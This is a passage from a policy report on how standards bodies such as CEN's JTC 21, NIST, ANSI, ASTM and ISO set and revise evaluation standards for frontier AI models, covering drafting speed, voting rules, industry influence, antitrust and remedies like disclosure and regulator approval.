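A workshop agreement can be quicker to produce than a full European standard because the participants in an open workshop approve the text, without a vote by national bodies. CEN published one in 2017 on how ethics committees should assess research. A group of laboratories could probably agree on a hacking test within a year by this route. But only a full European standard can become a harmonised standard, so developers that followed the workshop agreement would get no presumption of conformity. That seems right, since only the workshop's participants would have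 approved the text.

The Commission wants to give early documents more legal weight. In October 2026 it proposed changes to the EU's rules on standards that would cut the average time to set a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Companies could use interim outputs to support a claim of conformity, and other standards organisations could contribute. For frontier models the interim outputs would matter more than the shorter average, because even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, it would grow more than a hundredfold in four years.

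In 2025 NIST began a pilot of "zero drafts" to shorten the drafting stage. Its staff collect comments and write a first text for a standards body to take over. Early subjects included the documentation of datasets and models, and the testing of AI systems. Members of the standards body keep their usual rights to amend or reject the text, so this approach weakens consensus only slightly. NIST gains influence, because committees tend to argue about the text in front of them and may never consider a different approach. A European committee may also be reluctant to start from an American government's draft, especially where European and American laws differ. ETUC reported that JTC 21 declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC because of the specific European context.

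### New editions and expiry dates

Revising a standard quickly achieves little if the law still refers to the old edition. US federal regulations that incorporate a standard must name a specific edition, and the FAA accepts its small-aircraft standards edition by edition. This keeps the regulator in control, but each revision has to wait for approval, which takes about a year at the FAA.

Texas takes the opposite approach in its AI law by tying the legal defence to the most recent version of NIST's risk document. The law stays current without any action by the legislature, but companies have to watch for updates, and NIST can change what the defence requires without Texas's agreement. This is tolerable for a broad framework. It is riskier for an evaluation standard that carries a presumption of conformity, because a committee could weaken the test and immediately benefit its members' own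 companies.

As a compromise, each new edition could take effect after, say, 90 days unless the regulator objects. The regulator could concentrate on the changes that worry it, but it would need enough expert staff to notice them in time. Ninety days would usually be long enough to review a replacement set of hacking tasks, but a change to the number of attempts or the confidence level deserves express approval because it changes how strict the limit is.

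Expiry dates would retire old editions of a standard even if nobody had replaced them. ISO reviews its full standards at least every five years and can renew them indefinitely, while its workshop agreements last no more than six years. Both periods are far too long for a frontier test. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubled every seven months, it would grow about 380 times in five years. An evaluation standard might need to expire after 12 months.

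If the replacement is late, developers would lose their means of compliance through no fault of their own, and the regulator would be under pressure to extend the old test, much as the EU postponed its high-risk duties. The July FRONTIER Act instead places the risk on the verifier, which would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete.

It may be better for a test to expire when it stops working than on a fixed date. METR's warning about horizons above 16 hours is an example of a stated limit. A standard could similarly provide that a result no longer supports a presumption once the best models complete 90 per cent of the tasks. Some tests would then last for years and others for a few months. Developers would be less certain about when they needed to switch tests, and the body maintaining the tasks would need a harder set in reserve.

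### Government guidance in the meantime

A government institute can publish guidance without a vote. The EU code of practice and CAISI's draft on benchmark tests both appeared while the formal committees were still at work or had not started. An institute can also correct its guidance within weeks if a test proves misleading.

According to the November issue of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), JTC 21 has approved a project for a technical report that explains the structure and vocabulary of the coming standards, so that companies can prepare for them. This stopgap will set no requirements, but a company that has to reorganise its testing may save months by knowing roughly what to expect.

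Interim guidance tends to last because developers who have built their procedures around it have little reason to help write a standard that might require more, and officials may be content with a text they control. An institute under political pressure can also weaken guidance as quickly as it improved it. Both problems would be easier to spot if the institute published its reasons for each change and the date by which a committee should take over the subject.

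### Does speed come at the expense of consensus?

ETUC reported that some experts in JTC 21's working groups raised concerns about the emergency measures of October 2025. The committee's chair prepared an implementation plan meant to take those concerns into account.

An expert might understandably object, because anyone outside the small drafting group sees the text late, when its structure is hard to change. If JTC 21 skips the final vote, the standard may also be published without a correction that a national body attached to its yes vote at the enquiry.

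CEN and CENELEC replied that the drafting group would consist of experts already active in the work, and that every draft would still go to the working groups for final comments before the enquiry. The enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders. If JTC 21 skipped the final vote, it would address the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard, which it would begin immediately after the current one was published. CEN and CENELEC called the arrangement "exceptional and temporary".

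This is a good answer on the drafting group, because a few people have to write the first version of any text and the others can still object. It is less convincing on the comments. The first version could carry the presumption of conformity while the next was being prepared, and if the revision took as long as the original, companies would rely on a known mistake for two or three years. A national body that cared about its correction would also have a reason to vote no, since a yes vote would delay it, so the shortcut could produce more opposition than a normal vote.

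EN 18286 doesn't settle the matter. The working group agreed on its text unanimously on 14 October 2025, the first day of the meeting at which the boards adopted the measures, so the measures didn't bring about that agreement. The standard also seems to have had a final vote after all, because CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists a vote on formal approval as closing on 11 June 2026.

The risk management standard took longer because people disagreed about it. By December 2025, the working group was reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the draft. Removing the eight-week final vote would not have resolved any of them. Speed and consensus conflict here, because ignoring the requests would have saved months.

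But many of the delays had causes other than consensus. At JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, Commission officials blamed them largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC. Paying more experts to draft would shorten the work without taking away anybody's vote. Earlier checks by the Commission would help too. Drafters had to rewrite the cybersecurity standard extensively after the Commission found that it could not yet support a presumption of conformity. The Commission now plans to assess each requested standard before the enquiry, so that national bodies don't spend 12 weeks on a text it would reject.

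To speed up work on the standards the Commission had requested, the technical boards also postponed all other new AI projects on 30 September 2025, until JTC 21 had completed the enquiries on the requested standards and dealt with the comments. The request covers only high-risk systems, so a proposal to standardise the evaluation of frontier models would have had to wait.

For frontier tests, a committee could seek consensus once, on the rules for replacing tasks, and leave each replacement to a small group. Members might agree that new test networks must resemble real ones, that at least three laboratories must try them first, and that the group must publish its reasons. Members would not vote on every network, but they could change the rules or the group at the next revision. This would work for tasks, because laboratories can check whether the new set works as intended, but not for the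 acceptance threshold, which is a policy choice.

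## Who writes the standards, how they vote and what that does to independence

Any group that chooses new test tasks will need people who understand frontier models, and many of those people work for developers, who gain the most from an easy test. Standards bodies handle this conflict of interest mainly through their voting rules, under which votes are counted either by organisation or by country.

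### How the main bodies vote

ANSI accredits American standards bodies and sets minimum rules for them. Each body sorts its voters into interest categories, usually producers, users and general interest. ANSI customarily tests balance by whether any category fills more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards, or a majority of the seats on any other committee; none should. If a committee is unbalanced, the body has to try to recruit members from the missing groups.

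ASTM is stricter in some respects. Each organisation has one official vote, no matter how many of its employees attend, and producers may not outnumber all other voters combined.

Countries vote at ISO, CEN and CENELEC through their national standards bodies. Each body runs a "mirror committee", where companies, universities, charities and public authorities agree on the country's position. Experts from the same organisations also draft the text in international working groups, but they have no personal vote on the finished standard.

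| Body | Who votes | Votes needed | What happens to objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANSI-accredited bodies | Committee members, balanced by interest category | Typically two-thirds, with a majority of members responding | The committee answers each one and shows unresolved ones to all voters |
| ASTM | One vote per organisation | Two-thirds in the subcommittee, then 90 per cent in the main committee | The subcommittee needs a two-thirds vote to dismiss one as unpersuasive |
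| ISO | National bodies | Two-thirds of participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | A vote against counts only if it comes with technical reasons |
| CEN and CENELEC | National bodies | A qualified majority that gives larger countries more weight | The working group answers comments from the enquiry |

A draft can meet one of ISO's two conditions and fail the other. If 40 participating countries vote and 11 are against, the draft has more than two-thirds support but still fails because more than a quarter of the votes are against it.

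These majorities exclude abstentions, so JTC 21's 2025 vote on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard counted as unanimous. ETUC reported that 21 members approved, none opposed and five abstained.

Appeals at ANSI and ASTM concern procedure. At ISO, a national body can also appeal on technical grounds such as safety, but a charity or company that objects to a text must persuade its own country's standards body to appeal. In Europe, a country that loses a vote on a standard must still adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

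In 2022 the EU changed its law so that only national standards bodies may take the main decisions on standards the Commission requests, including whether to adopt them. The change mainly affected ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, where companies had voted directly.

### A ballot in a committee of thirty

Suppose an American committee is writing the hacking test for frontier models. It has ten producers (the developers), ten users and ten general-interest members, and a text needs two-thirds of the votes cast. The producers cannot pass anything alone, since they need ten allies to reach 20 votes. But they need very little help to block a text that everyone else supports:

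| What the 20 other members do | For | Against | Share in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All support the text | 20 | 10 | 66.7% | Passes |
| One votes against | 19 | 11 | 63.3% | Fails |
| One abstains | 19 | 10 | 65.5% | Fails |
| Four vote against | 16 | 14 | 53.3% | Fails |

A user who abstains because they have not had time to read the draft has the same effect on the result as a producers' ally who votes against it.

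Four of the general-interest members have ties to developers. One is a professor whose laboratory runs on free computing credits from a developer. Another is a consultant whose largest client is a developer. The third runs a testing firm that needs early access to unreleased models, and the fourth works for a charity with a developer's grant. If the committee counted these four with the producers, the developers' side would hold 14 seats, or 47 per cent, well above ANSI's usual limit of a third.

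With 14 votes, the developers' side can block any text alone. To pass one, it needs six votes from other members instead of ten. If nine of the other 16 members abstain, it needs none, because 14 votes to seven is exactly two-thirds.

The four have something to lose by opposing the developers, and the official categories do not show this. They may not always vote with the developers, though, and a professor may be willing to offend a sponsor.

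### Influence before the vote

Whoever writes the first draft of a standard has an advantage, as NIST does with its zero drafts. If a developer's draft of the hacking test allows ten attempts at each network, members could approve it unanimously without ever discussing whether to allow a hundred.

Influence also depends on staff time. Mueller and Yoo (2025) observe in *Taking Standards Seriously* that large corporations often employ people who do nothing but standards work, so they can respond to every proposal and submit many of their own. At JTC 21, the committee draft on risk management drew more than 1,300 comments and the one on quality management more than 1,100, according to ETUC. At five minutes a comment, reading them all would take 200 hours, or five working weeks. A charity with one part-time expert has to choose a few clauses to work on and trust others with the rest.

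Differences in experience widen the gap. *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), JTC 21's presentation to member states, lists the large number of experts new to drafting standards among the committee's difficulties. A newcomer may understand bias in hiring software very well but not know when to submit a comment for it to have any effect.

Developers also have data that nobody else can see. Suppose the committee wants to require 100 hours of elicitation, and a developer reports that its model's scores stop rising after 20. This may be true, but the other members cannot check it without access to the model, and they will be reluctant to impose 80 hours of apparently pointless work.

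National voting gives large companies another way to influence standards. A developer with offices in 15 European countries can put an employee on each country's mirror committee. The company has no vote at CEN, but it can help shape 15 national positions, while a small consumer group might help shape one or two. The final tally doesn't show this influence because it lists only countries.

### Who sits on JTC 21

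In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, published a count of JTC 21's members. More than half of those it identified came from companies or consultancies. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports that the sample contained 23 academics (16 per cent) and 13 people from civil society (9 per cent), which implies a total of roughly 143 people.

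The European Commission told the Ombudsman nearly the opposite. It cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

Both counts could be roughly accurate if they treat consultants differently. The Observatory counts a self-employed consultant with corporate clients as industry, but the same person might well tick "independent" in a questionnaire. The four members in the ballot example raise the same problem. Outsiders cannot check whether this explains the difference, because the full results are on CEN and CENELEC's internal platform. Like the Observatory, Gardhouse and colleagues describe the membership as largely from industry. They attribute the limited role of academia and civil society partly to a lack of resources and awareness.

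Headcount is a poor measure of power on a committee whose members vote by country. Some organisations can shape a draft but have no vote on the result. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group responsible for the risk management and quality management standards. ANEC, the consumer body, has experts in every working group, and ETUC leads the group on inclusiveness.

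The Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name the clients they represent, open the minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the standards would involve "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones. The Commission had told the Observatory that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with recent case law.

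The European Commission replied that it had no list of affiliations to publish. The platform where JTC 21 keeps its documents shows only which national body appointed each expert. The code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. A committee whose text may acquire legal effect can therefore work for years without the responsible public authority knowing who employs its members.

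In November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and noted that the Commission was working to involve civil society more in the process. The Ombudsman's announcement two days after the decision, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), led with the request for more openness. The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act on that request. The decision concerns the Commission's conduct, so it does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced.

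### Developers and the EU code

Developers had a more direct route into the code of practice. Article 56 of the AI Act lets the AI Office invite model providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academia and others "may support the process". The Commission followed this distinction. More than a thousand stakeholders could comment on the drafts, and model providers also had separate workshops with the independent experts who chaired the drafting.

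Gardhouse and colleagues report that, as the nine-month process neared its end, critics objected that several leading American providers had privileged access and too much influence over the final text. The way the Commission organised the work clearly gave providers extra access, but the effect of that access is harder to establish. A clause may have been weakened because a company lobbied against it or because the chairs decided it would not work, and the published drafts would look the same either way.

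Developers also had leverage outside the workshops because they could refuse to sign. A code that no major developer followed would be of little use to the AI Office, so the chairs had to consider what the companies would accept. Meta's refusal shows that the threat was real and suggests that the text did not give every company what it wanted.

### The case for having developers on the committee

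The people who train and operate frontier models know how those models fail, which safeguards users get around, and which tests sound sensible but measure nothing. Mueller and Yoo doubt that governments can match this knowledge, since private salaries for new AI PhDs can reach $800,000. They also expect companies that help write a standard to take it more seriously. Developers who find a standard unworkable may ignore it where the law leaves it optional, and may do only what its text requires where the law gives it weight.

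Mueller and Yoo make the broadest argument for private standards in AI. They admit that industry can capture a committee, but object to comparing real committees with an ideal regulator that does not exist. They argue that companies influence governments too, citing a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal communications with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public-interest groups did. On this view, a well-designed committee should be compared with a real agency to see which is easier to capture.

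They also doubt that industry would act as a bloc, because chip makers, cloud companies, model developers and firms that build applications on top of models want different things and can check one another. This argument is persuasive for AI standards in general, since a company that builds medical software on someone else's model would probably welcome a demanding test of that model. It is less persuasive for a test of catastrophic capabilities, because the few companies that have to pass it share an interest in being able to release their models.

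Even those companies may disagree, though not always to the public's benefit. A leading developer might support an expensive test because a smaller rival cannot afford it. Mueller and Yoo themselves warn that large firms may use standards to raise their competitors' costs.

Reputation is part of the proposed answer to weak standards. The argument is that if companies moved to a lenient committee while everyone else wrote a stricter standard, the public would notice and governments might step in. But few customers know which committee wrote the test used on a model, and the threat of regulation works only on companies that believe it. They may not believe it if the regulator depends on them for its technical knowledge.

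The case for using developers' knowledge is much stronger than the case for giving them votes. A committee can hear from developers, give them drafting work and answer their objections without letting them decide the result. But engineers may put less effort into a text that their employers cannot vote on, and those employers may save their best arguments for the regulator or the courts.

### A packed meeting

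The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many American states and cities adopt into law. In 1980 its members were due to vote on whether the code should approve plastic for conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings. An expert panel had already backed the proposal. Allied Tube & Conduit, the largest American maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to fill the meeting with new members who would vote against the proposal.

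The steel companies recruited 230 people and spent more than $100,000 on their membership and attendance. Allied's recruits included sales agents, staff from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. Group leaders told the recruits where to sit and when to vote, using walkie-talkies and hand signals. None of the recruits spoke against plastic conduit at the meeting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

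Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, appealed to the association's board. The board let the result stand, because the steel companies had got around the rules without breaking any. Indian Head then sued under antitrust law, and a jury put its losses at $3.8 million, which the law triples. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld Allied's liability.

The scheme was possible because anyone could join the association, turn up and vote. ASTM's rule of one vote per organisation would have stopped most of it, but an AI developer could get around that rule by funding several research groups and letting each apply for its own seat.

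### What antitrust law allows competitors to agree

Allied argued that it was in effect lobbying government, because so many governments adopt the code. American antitrust law generally protects companies that jointly ask public officials for a rule, even one that hurts their rivals. The Supreme Court refused to extend this protection to a company that votes on a private body's standard while having a financial interest in the outcome. Frontier developers can therefore petition Congress together for a limit on dangerous capabilities with fairly little antitrust risk, but they take more risk if they vote for the same limit in a standards committee.

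Standards bodies can be liable too. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable after volunteers used its name to suggest that Hydrolevel's new boiler safety device broke the society's code. One of the volunteers worked for Hydrolevel's main competitor. The volunteers acted through a letter interpreting the existing code, without a ballot. An AI committee would face the same risk whenever a small group ruled on whether a rival's evaluation followed the standard.

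Ordinary standards work is still lawful. Courts usually weigh its benefits against its harm to competition rather than condemning it automatically, as they would price-fixing. A 2004 Act confirmed this approach for standards bodies and spares those that register with the government from triple damages, but it does not protect the companies that take part. European competition guidelines give similar reassurance to bodies that let all competitors participate, work transparently, leave firms free not to follow the standard and give fair access to it.

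Developers can therefore discuss how many attempts a hacking test should allow, but they should not use the same meeting to discuss prices or coordinate release dates. An acceptance threshold, such as a rule that no model above a certain score may be sold, falls somewhere between the two because it also limits what competitors can sell.

Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. The suit does not concern a standard, but companies' lawyers may still advise them to say less in any meeting where competitors discuss holding back a model.

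Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the question. Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for work on test methods. For the threshold, a limit set by government would be safer than a waiver, because companies would not have to agree on one among themselves.

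### Industry ballots under a federal regulator

In American electricity regulation, the industry has a large vote on reliability standards, but a public agency makes the final decision. Congress made these standards compulsory for the grid in 2005, after a blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private non-profit, develops the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them.

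Under NERC's long-standing procedure, voters belong to ten segments, including transmission owners, generators, large and small electricity users, and government bodies. At least three-quarters of those who signed up for a ballot must respond, and a standard needs a two-thirds majority. Each segment carries equal weight however many companies join it, so generators would not gain influence by recruiting more companies. But a segment loses weight if fewer than ten of its members vote, which can easily happen to small consumers because they have the least time for ballots.

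FERC can approve a standard or send it back, but it cannot rewrite the text. It must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise, though it can order NERC to produce a standard on a particular problem. In its first large review, in 2007, FERC approved 83 of 107 proposed standards, ordered improvements to 56 of those 83, and left the other 24 pending. The grid got enforceable rules immediately, but the industry still had to improve many of them after approval.

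The power to order a standard matters because an industry can protect itself by never proposing one. NERC's rules also let its board act when voters repeatedly reject a standard that FERC has ordered. A frontier AI regulator would need a similar rule if developers could block the hacking test with the help of one abstention.

The comparison is too favorable to AI in one respect. FERC, like the FAA, can judge an industry proposal against past failures, but a regulator of frontier models would often depend on the developer's own results unless it could test the models itself.

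### Which remedies would help

Seat caps are the obvious remedy, but their effectiveness depends on how accurately members are classified. In the committee of thirty, the developers' side officially kept to its ten seats but had 14 in practice. One fix would be to count those 14 members together and reduce their combined weight to eight votes. The other 16 members could then pass a text if they all agreed, since they would hold 16 of the 24 votes, the two-thirds required.

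Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring consensus within each group of stakeholders. In their example, civil society has 15 per cent of a body's members, and most of them object to a text. The body could still declare consensus if nearly everyone else agreed and it had made a genuine effort to resolve the objections. A separate test for each group would prevent this. But in the committee of thirty, a two-thirds vote within a ten-member group requires seven votes, so four producers could block a text. In a vote of the whole committee, all ten producers would need one ally to do so. The four general-interest members with ties to developers could also block it by themselves under the separate test.

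A better rule for a safety test might require approval from two-thirds of the whole committee and a majority of the members without financial ties to developers. The 14 members with ties would then need votes from at least nine of the 16 unaffiliated members to pass a text, instead of six. They could still block a text, so the regulator would need a way to proceed if the committee deadlocked.

All of these rules depend on disclosure. Members could declare their employer, their main clients, and any grants, computing credits or special model access they receive from developers. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in a separate inquiry that the rules for its own expert groups require agendas and minutes to appear in a public register. The Commission argues that the expert group rules do not suit standards bodies, because members must declare that they have no conflict of interest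 and AI providers could not do so. This is a good reason not to exclude people with conflicts, but it does not justify keeping those conflicts secret.

The Commission also says that publishing the composition and documents of JTC 21 could affect CEN and CENELEC's business model. That concern has some force for drafts, but not for a list of members' employers, which nobody buys. Privacy is a more serious objection, but the committee could address much of it by naming the organisations and leaving out the individuals.

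The Commission's October 2026 proposal on European standards also aims to increase participation by smaller firms, The Brussels Times reported. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a technology policy group. Before adopting the proposal, the European Parliament and member states could add a duty to disclose affiliations.

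Public money can pay for people to take part who otherwise would not. On average the EU gives ANEC €1.37 million a year, the environmental coalition ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000 in operating grants, and Small Business Standards received €1.65 million in action grants. These grants cover standards work on every kind of product, from toys to machinery. ETUC's grant is about half the top salary that Mueller and Yoo quote for one new AI PhD. A frontier AI committee would need dedicated funding, perhaps from a levy on developers, distributed by a public body so that no company can cut off an expert it dislikes. Those experts would also need access to models so that they can run tests themselves instead of relying on the developer's account of the results.

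Governments could also vote. FAA staff sit on the small-aircraft committee, whereas Commission officials only observe JTC 21. National authorities can already join their countries' mirror committees, and the Commission has encouraged them to. A government testing institute would bring expertise that does not depend on a developer's goodwill. But its vote would be one among thirty, and officials who have voted for a text may find it awkward to reject it later. It would be wiser for the testing institute to vote and a different agency to review the result.

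Regulator approval is the strongest of these remedies because it works even when the others have failed. A regulator with its own test results can refuse a standard that a committee lacking independence passed unanimously. The regulator is less likely to notice what the committee left out, such as a cheap test that a developer's employee persuaded the drafters to omit two years earlier. Published minutes and a written record of rejected proposals would let the regulator ask about such omissions.
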